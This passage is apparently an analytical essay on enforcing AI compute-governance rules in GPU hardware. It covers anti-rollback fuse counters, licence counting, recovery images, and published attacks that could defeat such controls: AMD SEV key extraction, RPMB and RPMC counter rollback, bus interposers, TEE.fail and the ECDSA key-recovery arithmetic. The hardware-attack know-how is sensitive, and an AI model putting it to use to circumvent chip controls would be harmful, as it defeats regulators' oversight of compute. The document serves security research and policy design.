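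Spare copies cause a similar difficulty. DRIVE OS keeps two sets of firmware so that the machine can start from one if the other fails. It raises the counter only to the lower of their two security versions, because otherwise the spare would not work when it was needed. An out-of-date spare therefore keeps the counter from rising past the spare's own version.

So a chip that runs B today may still accept A tomorrow. A regulator has to check the counter itself, and Petrie proposes adding its value to the chip's attestation report if it isn't already there. DRIVE OS records whether the burn succeeded, failed or never took place, but it passes that record to the operating system, which in a data centre belongs to the owner. A stricter design would block useful computing until the burn had succeeded. A bad voltage reading would then leave some honest customers with idle chips, which a chipmaker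 might well resist.

Malware could also disable a device by raising its counter too far. If it burned the whole row of fuses, the device would reject all its existing firmware. The maker could restore it only with a release carrying the highest possible number, which would leave no room for another increase. On production devices, Nvidia's start-up software locks the fuses before handing control to the operating system, to prevent what Nvidia calls "malicious over-ratcheting".

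### Recovery images

An honest owner sometimes needs rollback. Microsoft's *Seamless crisis prevention and recovery*, a set of rules for PC firmware, requires a device to return to its previous version, without asking the user, if an update fails halfway. Recovery is also one of three principles in Special Publication 800-193, which the US standards agency NIST finished in May 2018. The draft of that publication, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), lists the three principles as protecting firmware from unauthorised change, detecting corruption, and restoring firmware and critical data to a sound state.

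To recover, a device needs a known good copy of its firmware and settings. Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery* describes this copy, the recovery image, as stored apart from the main copy and ready to be written over it. In the simplest arrangement, according to Microchip's *Dedicated Recovery Image*, the recovery image is an earlier version that stays write-protected except when someone sets a new recovery point.

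A recovery image that holds an earlier firmware version creates a problem for a governed chip. Suppose the recovery image is release A, with security version 4, and the counter has risen to 5. If the counter applies to the recovery image, a machine whose main copy becomes corrupted won't start. If the counter doesn't apply, an owner can corrupt the main copy on purpose and the machine will restore A.

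Updating in the right order can solve most of this problem. The device installs B, confirms that it works, replaces the recovery image with B and only then raises the counter. A remains usable until the counter is raised, so the interval should be short. The other solution is to limit what the recovery image can do. Microchip mentions a cut-down version designed to start an update. On a governed chip, a dishonest owner would gain nothing useful from recovery firmware that could fetch and verify a current release but couldn't run any AI workload.

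NIST's guidelines treat the owner as the party to protect, because they are meant to help owners whose machines come under destructive attack. This assumption matters when critical data is recovered. If a device kept its minimum firmware version in rewritable memory, restoring last month's settings could also restore last month's minimum. Storing the minimum in burned fuses avoids this problem, but counters in separate memory chips need their own protection.

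### Counting licences with fuses

If a fuse counter also records used licences, as Petrie would prefer, the chip accepts licence number k only if k > c. Firmware may still have s equal to c, because the chip has to start the same firmware every day, whereas it must never accept the same licence twice.

Each licence then uses up a fuse, and licences are issued much more often than security fixes. At an assumed 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles a second), Petrie's sample licence of 10^15 cycles lasts about 6.8 days. Petrie guesses that a chip might have "10s or 100s" of unused fuse bits. A chip with 64 could record 64 licences, enough for about 14 months. After that it could not record another, and it would stop working even for an honest owner.

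To get five years out of 64 fuses, the regulator would have to issue licences of about 28 days, or 4.2 × 10^15 cycles. The result depends heavily on the number of spare fuses, which only the chipmaker knows:

| Spare fuses | Chip's life with 6.8-day licences | Licence length needed for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 months | 114 days |
| 64 | 14 months | 28.5 days |
| 256 | 4.8 years | 7.1 days |

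Longer licences weaken the regulator's control somewhat. If the regulator refuses to renew, a chip that has just loaded a 28-day licence keeps working for four weeks instead of one, and thousands of chips can do a good deal of training in that time. An owner who has saved up three unused 28-day licences could continue for another twelve weeks. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie proposes that regulators require signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

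Losing power also uses up fuses, because each restart needs a new licence. A chip with 64 fuses can therefore be powered up at most 64 times. If maintenance and power cuts switched it off every ten days on average, its fuses would run out within about 21 months, and longer licences would not help. A chip with a few dozen spare fuses probably needs either larger protected memory or Petrie's fallback, a fresh signature from the regulator at each start.

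### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what buyers do with a GPU, and the attempt failed within weeks. In early 2021, gamers could hardly buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia designed its new GeForce RTX 3060 to mine Ethereum at half the normal speed. A company spokesman said that "a secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*. Nvidia also said that rolling back to an older driver wouldn't restore the mining speed, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*.

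About a month after the RTX 3060 launched, Nvidia itself released a beta driver, 470.05, that lifted the card's cryptomining limit. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* quotes the company as saying that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver. Some miners seem to have needed altered firmware too, but Tom's Hardware got the full speed without it.

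An anti-rollback counter would not have blocked this driver, because it was newer than the previous ones and signed by Nvidia. Every maker of governed chips faces the same risk from its own signed test builds. Withdrawing the download didn't remove the copies people already had. This left Nvidia with a rollback problem, since its later drivers could restore the limit only for people who installed them. To block the faulty driver, Nvidia would have had to store a minimum driver version in a part of the card that the owner couldn't change, then raise that minimum on every card.

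Petrie thinks offline licensing would be simpler to build than the mining limiter, because the chip only has to count cycles, not identify what the owner is computing. That seems right, but the simpler design wouldn't have prevented this mistake. The lesson for governed chips is mostly about how the maker handles its internal builds. For example, it could sign them with a separate key that chips on sale don't accept.

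### Old AMD firmware and keys that depend on the version

The best-documented rollback attack on a device that had to prove something to an outsider targeted AMD's server processors. Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts the memory of a cloud customer's virtual machine so that the cloud company can't read it. The processor proves that this protection is on using an endorsement key, a signing key unique to the chip and certified by AMD. The cloud company owns the hardware that is meant to guard against it, much like the owner of a governed chip.

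In *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), Buhren, Werling and Seifert examined Naples, the first generation of AMD's Epyc line. Older firmware for its security processor had a flaw in how it checked signatures. AMD had already fixed the flaw, but the chip had no rollback protection, so the researchers could load a vulnerable release onto a fully updated machine. They then used the flaw to run their own code, extracted the endorsement keys of three processors, and confirmed that signatures made with those keys verified against AMD's certificates.

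Updating the firmware afterwards did not help, because an endorsement key stayed valid for the life of the processor. With one extracted key, a cloud company could claim SEV protection on a machine that didn't have it. If a customer's settings allowed a virtual machine to move between servers, someone with access to the server's management tools could also use the key to pose as a legitimate destination and decrypt its memory, even if the original server had no flaw.

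AMD had one crude way to stop the rollback, which was to change a fuse setting so that the chip trusted a different signing key. This would have disabled every release signed with the old key. Buhren and colleagues looked at ten firmware files from five circuit board makers and found no sign that AMD had done this. The change would not have been enough, because keys already extracted would still have worked and customers could not tell whether a given machine had the new setting.

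The researchers proposed making the endorsement key depend on the firmware version. A key derivation function, or KDF, turns a secret and some other inputs into a new secret, and nobody can work backwards from the result. If S is the secret in the chip's fuses, the steps are:

1. The boot ROM computes S₁ = KDF(version of the security processor's operating system, S), then blocks access to S.
2. That operating system computes S₂ = KDF(version of the SEV firmware, S₁).
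3. The SEV firmware derives its endorsement key from S₂.

An old firmware release can still start, but it gets an old key. The customer asks AMD for the certificate for this chip running the current firmware versions, and a signature made with the old key does not verify against that certificate.

AMD adopted the principle in SEV-SNP, a later version of the technology. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains that each certificate covers one physical processor with one set of firmware. According to enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI*, newer firmware can also compute the keys for older versions, so that it can carry secrets across an update. A chain of hashes can do this. If the key for version 7 is the hash of the key for version 8, firmware at version 8 can compute both, but firmware at version 7 can't compute the key for version 8.

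Anyone who obtains the secret at the start of the chain can still compute the key for any version and pass off old firmware as current. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack that extracts this secret on Milan, the third generation of Epyc, using software alone.

Version-bound keys are also less useful to a regulator than to a cloud customer. They expose a rollback without preventing it, which is enough when the customer can respond by withholding its data. A chip that has gone back to release A doesn't need licences or anything else from the regulator, and its owner may be content to let the reports stop. The keys become useful to the regulator if missing reports lead to consequences such as an inspection or a ban on further purchases, but a counter that blocks release A is still better protection.

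### Whether the H100 is already good enough

Petrie argues that the H100 already has the features needed for firmware-based licensing, citing the passage about the CEC in Nvidia's product brief, which mentions "rollback protection and key revocation". Petrie reasons that rollback protection requires secure memory to store the minimum allowed firmware version, so the H100 must have some, though nobody outside Nvidia knows how much of it is free.

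Scher and Thiergart (2024) read the same brief but are more sceptical in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They say H100s "appear to have" rollback protection but call it "likely not sufficiently secure", and think new chips could be needed. They also think firmware-based licences on current chips are very unlikely to hold up against a state unless inspectors add something like security cameras.

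The reports disagree less than they appear to, because Scher and Thiergart consider a government using state resources to cheat on a treaty, whereas Petrie wants a quick stopgap. Neither report includes tests of an H100. Scher and Thiergart also say they have low confidence in most of their feasibility estimates, so their doubt is an informed guess.

The H100 very probably has some form of rollback protection, which would probably stop an owner who only tries to load an old file. That is far from enough to show that the protection is adequate for licensing. Nvidia could answer several open questions by publishing how many times the counter can increase, what triggers an increase, and whether it has increased on chips already sold. The counter's location matters just as much. The brief attributes rollback protection to the CEC, not the GPU, so the minimum version may be stored outside the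 processor it is supposed to protect.

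## Version counters stored outside the processor

A chip that reads back a saved record has to check that the record is genuine (integrity) and that it is the latest one (freshness). A signature proves only integrity. Fuses can provide freshness for a number that seldom changes, such as a minimum firmware version, but a record that changes every day usually has to go in a memory chip that the owner can reach.

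Suppose a governed chip keeps a signed record of its remaining allowance in flash memory. An owner who copies the record on 1 March, when it shows 30 days left, can write it back on 31 March and get another 30 days. The signature is still valid, so this works every month. Encrypting the record wouldn't help, because the owner never needs to read it. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) describes the same problem in cloud computing, where an operator could look at confidential data and then restore an older audit log to hide it.

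The usual remedy is a counter that the owner can't lower. Each time the chip saves a record, it puts a new number n in the record and raises the counter c to match. At the next start, it accepts the record only if

the signature is valid and n = c.

The test for firmware was s ≥ c, because a chip should accept newer releases. Here the chip should accept only the latest record, so the two numbers must be equal. If the power fails after the chip saves the record but before it raises the counter, the numbers differ and the chip locks out an honest owner. Hartono and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their design.

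### Three places to keep the count

A fuse counter sits on the processor die and needs no key. The two common alternatives are in separate memory chips, so the processor needs a way to check that messages from those chips are genuine.

A Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) is a small area inside a storage chip, such as the eMMC chips in many phones. The processor and the storage chip share a secret key, which the factory sets once. To write to the area, the processor sends the data with a message authentication code, a short number computed from the message and the key. The message includes the chip's write counter, which goes up by one after every successful write, so the chip rejects a copy of an earlier message. Anyone can read the data. According to Prado, in *RPMB, a secret place inside the eMMC*, nobody should be able to read or erase the key.

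Replay Protected Monotonic Counters (RPMC) are an extension to the flash chips that hold firmware on PC circuit boards. The extension protects only the counters, so the processor keeps its encrypted record in ordinary flash and uses a counter to check whether the record is current. The processor and the flash chip share a permanent root key and derive a temporary key from it for each session. The processor authenticates each request to raise the counter. When the processor reads the counter, the chip authenticates its reply and includes a random number from the request, so an attacker can't pass off an old reply as a current one.

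| | Fuses on the die | RPMB | RPMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it authenticates | Nothing; the count is physically irreversible | Writes to a small data area | Increases of a counter and reports of its value |
| Who holds the shared key | No key needed | Processor and storage chip | Processor and flash chip |
| How often it can change | Dozens to a few hundred times | About 4.3 billion times | About 4.3 billion times, then back to zero on tested chips |
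| If the part is replaced | The processor goes with it | The processor may refuse to set up a new chip | The processor may refuse the new chip's key |

The RPMC standard doesn't specify what happens when a counter reaches its maximum, so a counter can return to zero. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) pushed counters past the maximum on chips from Winbond, Macronix and GigaDevice, which took four to six weeks of continuous increases. If a counter that held a minimum firmware version returned to zero, every old release would become acceptable again. Macronix replied that reaching the maximum would take about 680 years at the minimum update interval.

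The key shared by the processor and the memory chip is a more practical weakness. An attacker who extracts it from the memory chip can pose as either one, because the key that checks a message authentication code can also create one.

### Lowering a phone's counter

Researchers at the Netherlands Forensic Institute accidentally triggered the data wipe on a Blackphone 2, a privacy-focused phone from 2015, while trying to guess its password. After thirty wrong passwords, the phone discards the key to the user's data and raises an anti-rollback counter in RPMB. Restoring a backup of the main storage didn't help, because the phone had tied the key in the backup to the old counter value.

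In *Exploiting RPMB authentication in a closed source TEE implementation*, Fukami, Buurke and Geradts (2024) reproduced the wipe on a test phone and reversed it. They removed the storage chip with hot air and found the RPMB key stored inside it as plain text. The wipe had raised the counter from 16 to 17, and starting the phone with only the main storage restored had raised it to 18. They used the key to set the counter back to 16 and restored the backup again, and the phone started with its data intact. They say a skilled engineer could do the soldering. They also extracted keys from a Samsung and a SanDisk chip used in other phones.

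The forged write raised the storage chip's write counter, so the phone could in principle have detected the forgery. But the processor kept no permanent record of the count and read the current value from the storage chip. Fukami and colleagues suggest that the designers may have wanted to avoid locking users out after accidental data corruption. A stricter check might not have been enough, because an attacker with the key could program that key into another storage chip and advance its write counter to the expected number.

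The phone has one sensible protection against swapped parts. After programming the key into its first storage chip, it records this in a fuse and never sends the key again. This stops an attacker from fitting a blank chip and intercepting the key, but it also stops an owner from replacing a failed chip. The researchers notified the phone's maker, Silent Circle, and the chip's maker, SK Hynix, in mid-2023 and report no response from either.

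### Writing to RPMB without the key

An attacker may not need the key. In *Keyless Entry* (2024, updated November 2025), Fukami and Buurke used electromagnetic pulses to make the storage chip skip its check of the authentication code. They tested three Samsung eMMC models on a laboratory rig and succeeded on two. The third stopped responding while they were looking for its weak spots, so they couldn't try the attack on it.

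Once the researchers knew where and when to aim the pulses, they needed fewer than ten attempts on a new chip of each of the two models. The equipment cost less than $7,000. A hundred further rounds of pulses corrupted some of the user's data, which an attacker with a backup could restore. The software they examined had no protection against faults and treated any nonzero result as approval, so many errors would have the same effect as a correct code.

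On the same two models, publicly known maintenance commands let someone rewrite the storage chip's firmware. Fukami and Buurke say this breaks RPMB without any pulses. Samsung investigated their report and assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2024-31955.

### Laptops that accepted expired records

Werling and colleagues attacked the limit on wrong PIN guesses in Windows computers. A trusted platform module (TPM) counts the wrong guesses and locks after 32. In most modern PCs, the TPM is firmware on a security processor inside the main chip, and it stores the encrypted count in flash memory on the circuit board. Restoring an older copy of the count should therefore give the attacker a new set of guesses.

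The researchers first tried copying the flash and writing the old copy back. Seven of nine computers detected this. The other two, AMD desktops without RPMC, accepted the old record. To attack computers with RPMC, the researchers built a bus interposer, a device placed between two components to read or change the signals they exchange. Its main component was a microcontroller costing about $5. The interposer defeated the protection in two ways.

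On an HP laptop with an AMD processor, the interposer blocked each request to raise the counter and reported success. The flash chip authenticates the value it returns when the processor reads the counter, but not the success message. Intel's firmware reads the counter after every increase, but AMD's did not. Western Digital's *Replay Attack Vulnerabilities in RPMB Protocol Applications* had described a related weakness in RPMB and left the fix to the suppliers of processors and their software.

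On a Framework laptop with an Intel processor, a well-timed voltage dip made the Winbond flash chip reveal its temporary key in about a second. The key should have been useless after a restart, but Intel's firmware derived it from the same input every time. Extracting the key once therefore let an interposer between the chip and the processor forge counter values from then on.

Both methods worked reliably. The worst-case time to guess a four-digit Windows Hello PIN fell from 69 days to 40 hours. For a six-digit PIN on BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, the time fell from 19 years to 20 days. These times are calculated from measured guessing speeds. In the live demonstrations, the researchers started 235 guesses below the correct PIN.

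The researchers first warned Winbond about voltage faults in January 2025 and told AMD about the missing check in February 2026. When they published in November 2026, neither company had committed to a fix. TechRadar reports in *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* that AMD has since assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-43613, and quotes Intel as saying that the work "did not demonstrate a vulnerability in an Intel component." The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Откат чипа флеш-памяти сдвинул худший перебор 6-значного PIN BitLocker с 19 лет* that AMD plans patches between November 2026 and February 2027. Those patches will need rollback protection too, or an attacker could reload the old firmware.

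The source of each failure largely determines who can repair it:

| Failure | Source | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Readable key in the Blackphone's storage chip | Storage part | New chips that keep the key in internal fuses |
| Pulses that bypass Samsung's check | Storage part | Repeated checks with random delays |
| Key leak from Winbond flash | Storage part | Redesigned silicon |
| No check of the Blackphone's write counter | Processor's handling | Software that remembers the expected value |
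| No confirmation of increases on AMD | Processor's handling | Firmware update |
| Same input for Intel's temporary key at every start | Key management | Firmware update that uses random input |
| Blackphone key not tied to one storage chip | Key management | Key derived partly from the storage chip's ID |

A governed chip's maker could fix its own firmware, but it would depend on its memory supplier for the first three repairs. Even then, it couldn't simply mail new flash chips to its customers. During the research, the Framework laptop's flash chip failed, and the processor would not accept a replacement with a different root key. Framework told the researchers that it could only replace the entire main board.

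### Licence records on AI chips

None of these studies tested an AI chip, and Werling and colleagues found no commercial product that uses RPMC to prevent firmware rollback. An AI chip's minimum firmware version changes rarely enough to stay in fuses, but licensing data changes too often for that.

A chip that saved its usage meter once a minute would make about 526,000 writes a year. At that rate, a row of 128 fuses would last two hours. Hartono and colleagues list a limit of 1.05 million writes for a counter that Intel offered in some processors, enough for two years, and as few as 300,000 for a TPM, enough for seven months. RPMB's limit of 4.3 billion would last about 8,000 years, so a designer might choose it for this reason.

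The chip could save its remaining allowance less often, such as once an hour. But if it deducted each hour only after using it, an owner could cut the power after 59 minutes and get those minutes back. The chip should therefore deduct each hour from the saved allowance before using it. An owner who cut the power would then lose up to an hour of computing.

Petrie's design doesn't save the meter, but the chip still has to store the highest licence ID it has used. If the owner can restore an old copy of that memory, the chip will accept the same licence every week for as long as the hardware lasts.

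Restoring an old record would be easier for a chip's owner than for a laptop thief, because the 20 days for BitLocker are spent guessing PINs, while a licence needs only one restored record each time it runs out. If fitting an interposer took an hour of skilled work per board, ten thousand boards would need about five person-years. The interposers could then work unattended, whereas the attack on AMD's server processors required waiting at each restart for a voltage dip that happened to succeed. Whether this would work on a particular GPU depends on where its maker keeps the record and how the processor checks it.

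Keeping the counter inside the processor looks safer. The three Intel computers without RPMC all rejected the old copy, probably because of a timer-based counter in the processor's management engine. The researchers tried only a simple restore on those machines, so a determined attacker might still succeed, but they recommend that Intel return to this kind of counter.

### Asking the regulator at every start

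The other solution is to avoid relying on anything saved locally. Petrie's fallback for chips without protected memory does this with a fresh challenge:

1. The chip generates a random number at start-up and sends it to the regulator with its device ID.
2. The regulator decides whether the chip may still run, then signs the number, the ID and an allowance.
3. The chip checks the signature and both numbers, and keeps the allowance in working memory, which is erased when the power goes off.

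If the random number in each request has 128 unpredictable bits, a saved reply has a negligible chance of ever matching a new request. An interposer can block the reply but can't forge one. The chip still needs a trustworthy source of random numbers and genuine firmware to check the reply.

SCONE, the software on which Hartono and colleagues built their system, can report every save to a remote server, but this is slow. It therefore also offers a local file, which is faster but makes rollback possible again. An AI chip would need to contact the regulator only when it started or used up its allowance, so even a delay of several seconds would hardly matter.

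The serious drawback is the need for a connection to the regulator. After a power cut at a site with ten thousand chips, the regulator would have to answer ten thousand requests before the whole cluster could resume. Staff at an isolated data centre would have to carry the requests out and the replies back in, and they couldn't collect replies in advance because the chips wouldn't have generated their random numbers yet. If the regulator's service failed, every chip that restarted would stay idle. The regulator would also need its signing key available day and night, which makes the key harder to protect than one used only for a weekly batch of licences.

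If chips need the regulator to answer a fresh challenge at each restart, the regulator could stop a data centre by not replying. Buyers in other countries may object most to this control. But for a site that already has a reliable connection, a fresh challenge is much safer than a counter in a replaceable memory chip. Local counters make more sense at isolated sites, where inspectors would also need to check the boards for interposers.

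## Separate security chips on the board and attacks on their wiring

A bus interposer can sit between any two parts on a circuit board, including a GPU and the security chip that checks its firmware. That check provides little protection without binding, which is the assurance that a security chip is connected to, and controls, the processor whose integrity it attests to.

The binding between the security chip and the GPU can fail even if nobody can break into the security chip and the GPU has no bugs. If the owner reroutes the GPU to a different copy of the firmware, the security chip will accurately report on firmware that the GPU isn't running.

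### The security chip on an H100 board

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together how the H100 starts, using Nvidia's scattered documents and their own experiments. They identify its external root of trust as the CEC1736, a small controller from Microchip. A firmware file mentioned in Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article for an H100 server, carries the same part number. Microchip's *CEC173x Trust Shield and Secure Boot* describes how this family of controllers starts a machine:

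1. The controller powers on before anything else. It holds the main processor in reset, so that the processor can't run, and cuts it off from its flash memory.
2. The controller copies the firmware from flash into its own memory and checks the signature.
3. If the signature is good, the controller releases the processor. If not, it can check a backup copy.

Nvidia may have configured its version differently. According to *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the controller on an H100 board manages the flash and is the root of trust for updating it. The controller authenticates the firmware of FSP, the security processor inside the GPU, and FSP's boot ROM then authenticates it again. Forged firmware would therefore fail the second check even if an owner bypassed the controller.

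Old firmware is a harder case because its signature is genuine. Nertney (2023) writes in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that Nvidia added the external chip in the Ampere generation to check whether firmware was still valid or had been revoked. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether the GPU also keeps a minimum version of its own. If it doesn't, an owner who bypassed the external chip could start an old release, and the boot ROM would accept it.

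The forum thread lists the external chip as the start of the chain "if present", which suggests that the GPU can start on a board without one. If so, the GPU doesn't require a signal from the external chip, and the binding between them holds only if the owner doesn't modify the board.

### Listening to the bus

The least intrusive attack is to eavesdrop on the wiring between chips. In many older laptops the TPM is a separate chip, and BitLocker can store the disk key in it. The TPM releases the key at start-up once the machine has loaded the expected software, and on many of these laptops the key then crosses the board unencrypted. In 2019 Pulse Security, a New Zealand firm, showed how to read it from the wires with cheap equipment, even though the TPM and the processor both worked as intended. A start-up PIN stops a thief from doing this, because the TPM won't release the key without it.

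Listening to the board's wiring gives the owner of a governed chip very little unless a secret crosses it. Checking a firmware signature needs no secret. The secret most worth stealing is the GPU's device identity key, the private key that its attestation reports rely on. According to Nertney, Nvidia burns this key into fuses on the die and destroys all other copies during manufacture. Gu and colleagues, relying on Nvidia's patents, say that only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. The key should therefore never appear on the board's wires.

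### Checking one copy and running another

Changing the traffic can do more damage, especially if a chip checks something and then reads it again. In Microchip's sequence, the controller checks the copy of the firmware in its own memory. If the processor then fetches the firmware from flash itself, an interposer could supply the approved release for the check and a different one when the processor boots, without forging anything the controller sees. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

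The remedy is to fetch the firmware once, then check and run that same copy. The GPU's internal secure boot seems to work this way, since Nertney says hardware prevents anyone from modifying the firmware between loading and the next reset. The gap therefore probably doesn't let an owner run unsigned code on an H100. It could still let an owner run an old signed release if the external chip is the only part that checks the version.

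According to EE World's *Root of trust devices accelerate secure manufacturing and deployment*, the CEC1736 monitors the flash bus to protect firmware at both the time of check and the time of use. But a monitor can check only the signals that reach it, so an interposer between the monitor and the GPU could change the firmware without the monitor detecting it. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on an H100 board.

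Researchers have exploited a similar gap in server memory. In 2024, a team including KU Leuven researchers published BadRAM, an attack that makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. An attacker can then reach protected data through the address that the processor doesn't protect. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for such duplicates at start-up. The team's next attack, Battering RAM, uses an interposer that behaves normally during that check and later redirects addresses "with just a flip of a switch", in the researchers' words (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven says that the interposer costs less than 50 euros and that the attack leaves no trace.

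### Disabling or replacing the security chip

An attacker can also target the security chip itself. Cisco's Trust Anchor module, the root of trust in many of the company's routers and switches, checks the start-up code and resets the machine if the check fails. In 2019 Red Balloon Security reported that the module was a programmable chip that loaded its configuration from external, rewritable memory, and that nothing authenticated this data. Someone with administrator access to a router could change the configuration so that the module no longer enforced the check.

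The CEC1736 shouldn't have the same weakness, because it starts from its own ROM. According to Nvidia's attestation documentation, external roots of trust in its switch systems keep their firmware in internal flash and include it in the measurements they report. An owner can still update an H100's external chip through the server. When an update fails because the server's Secure Boot is on, Dell advises the administrator to turn Secure Boot off. The external chip has to verify every update itself, because the owner can turn off the server's protections.

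Replacing the chip is cruder but can work just as well. In 2023 Kaspersky, a security company, examined a counterfeit Trezor hardware wallet, a device that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency. It looked and worked like a genuine wallet, but criminals had replaced its microcontroller and loaded firmware that generated keys they could predict. This also removed the wallet's safeguards, which ran on the original microcontroller. A replacement security chip on a GPU board could likewise approve anything, unless the GPU could recognise the original.

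### TEE.fail

The most relevant experiment for AI servers attacked the memory of the host, the server's main processor, not the GPU's security chip. It targeted the trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that a processor encrypts and shields from whoever runs the server. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a virtual machine protected in this way to send work to the GPU.

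Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail* (2025), built an interposer that intercepts traffic on DDR5, the memory in current servers. They assembled it for under $1,000 from second-hand supplies, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They compare this cost with an estimate of about $170,000 from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020), which attacked an earlier generation of memory by observing which addresses a protected program used. The new attack also requires control of the operating system, which a server's owner already has.

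The data on the bus is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic. Writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so a listener can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. This is enough to recover a signing key. Intel's software signs with ECDSA, a scheme that uses a new secret number k for each signature. The signature is a pair of numbers, r and s. The first depends on k alone, and if h is the hash of the message, d the private key and n a public constant, the second is

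s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n.

Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to find the private key:

d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n.

To compute r, the software splits k into short pieces and uses each piece to choose an entry from a table. With four-bit pieces, for example, a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups in a table of 16 entries. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry, matched it with what crossed the bus during the lookups, and recovered k piece by piece from a single signing operation.

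The key the researchers took from an Intel machine certifies the keys that sign the machine's attestation reports. Intel's service rated the machine "UpToDate", its fully trusted status. The stolen key let them sign SGX or TDX reports for software running without any protection.

They also attacked AMD's Zen 5 server processors, which have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software. The feature doesn't hide the encrypted data from an interposer on the memory bus, and the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a protected virtual machine. This shows that AMD's memory encryption leaks, but the keys belonged to the software in the virtual machine and were not AMD's own attestation keys.

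The researchers then targeted dstack, a toolkit for running applications inside TDX. They ran a notebook tool and a chatbot interface outside any TEE, yet both passed Nvidia's attestation. The Nvidia report was real, but it came from a GPU in a different computer. A customer relies on the protected virtual machine to confirm which GPU is doing the work, and the forged Intel report made an unprotected machine look protected. The weakness in the host processor's memory encryption therefore broke the binding between the host and the GPU.

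A few weeks earlier, *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reported WireTap, another attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue. WireTap used the same principle on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. Battering RAM differs from both attacks because it changes where data goes.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | Listens | Redirects addresses | Listens |
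| Protection defeated | SGX | SGX and SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Would an integrity check on memory help? | No | Yes | No |

Intel says that an integrity mode in its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. An integrity check detects altered data, but it doesn't stop an eavesdropper from recognising when data repeats.

How much TEE.fail matters to a governed chip depends on whether the GPU or the host enforces the rule. A licence check inside the GPU doesn't use the host's memory encryption, and the H100's memory sits inside the package, where this kind of interposer can't reach. Gu and colleagues say that Nvidia leaves that memory unencrypted because it considers opening the package impractical. But a program in a protected virtual machine on the host might report the chip's location or workload, and the owner could forge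 that report with a stolen host key.

One stolen key might be enough to sign for a whole data centre if the regulator checks only that each signature is genuine. However, Intel's certificates tie the key to one processor, so a regulator that kept a list of processors would notice many servers sharing an identity. The owner would then have to extract a key from each server. Ten thousand GPUs, at eight per server, would require 1,250 extractions, or about five person-years if each took a day.

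### The reply that physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD replied that their threat models, which define the attacks a product should resist, exclude physical attacks like these. Intel said of WireTap and Battering RAM that it had described the limits of this memory encryption in 2021 and didn't plan to issue a CVE identifier. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

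This position is reasonable for customers of a large cloud company, which has guards and a reputation to lose. It fits less well with how companies sell the technology. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) notes that all three chipmakers promote it for servers at remote sites, where physical access is a leading threat. In the same piece, HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, says buyers may not realise physical attacks are excluded.

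Nvidia set a different boundary. Nertney puts "sophisticated" physical attacks out of scope but lists protection against basic ones as a goal: "Interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code." Nvidia itself encrypts traffic over PCIe, the connection between the host and the GPU, but it relies on the processor makers to protect the host's memory, and they exclude interposers. Nvidia was therefore promising protection that its partners had never offered. Its exclusion of sophisticated attacks is hard to apply here, because the attack costs under $1,000.

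Intel's reply leaves out the main threat to a governed chip, which is a physical attack by its own operator. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected, and says owners can demonstrate which machines they control. A cloud customer can follow that advice by choosing a better operator, but a regulator can't, because the operator is the suspected attacker. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes trusted execution environments (TEEs) as separating the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it. Governance needs that separation to hold against physical attacks too. A regulator would have to write its own threat model, stating which attacks a chip must survive and at what cost to the attacker, and pay a laboratory to try them.

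### Encrypted links and encrypted memory

Nvidia's encryption of PCIe traffic is a good example of how to protect a bus. The GPU and the virtual machine agree on keys through SPDM, a standard protocol for communicating securely with devices, and then encrypt the traffic with AES-GCM. Each end counts the messages and uses the count in the encryption, so identical data is encrypted differently each time. Each message also carries a tag that lets the receiver detect any change. If someone replays an old message, decryption fails because the receiver's count has increased since that message was first sent.

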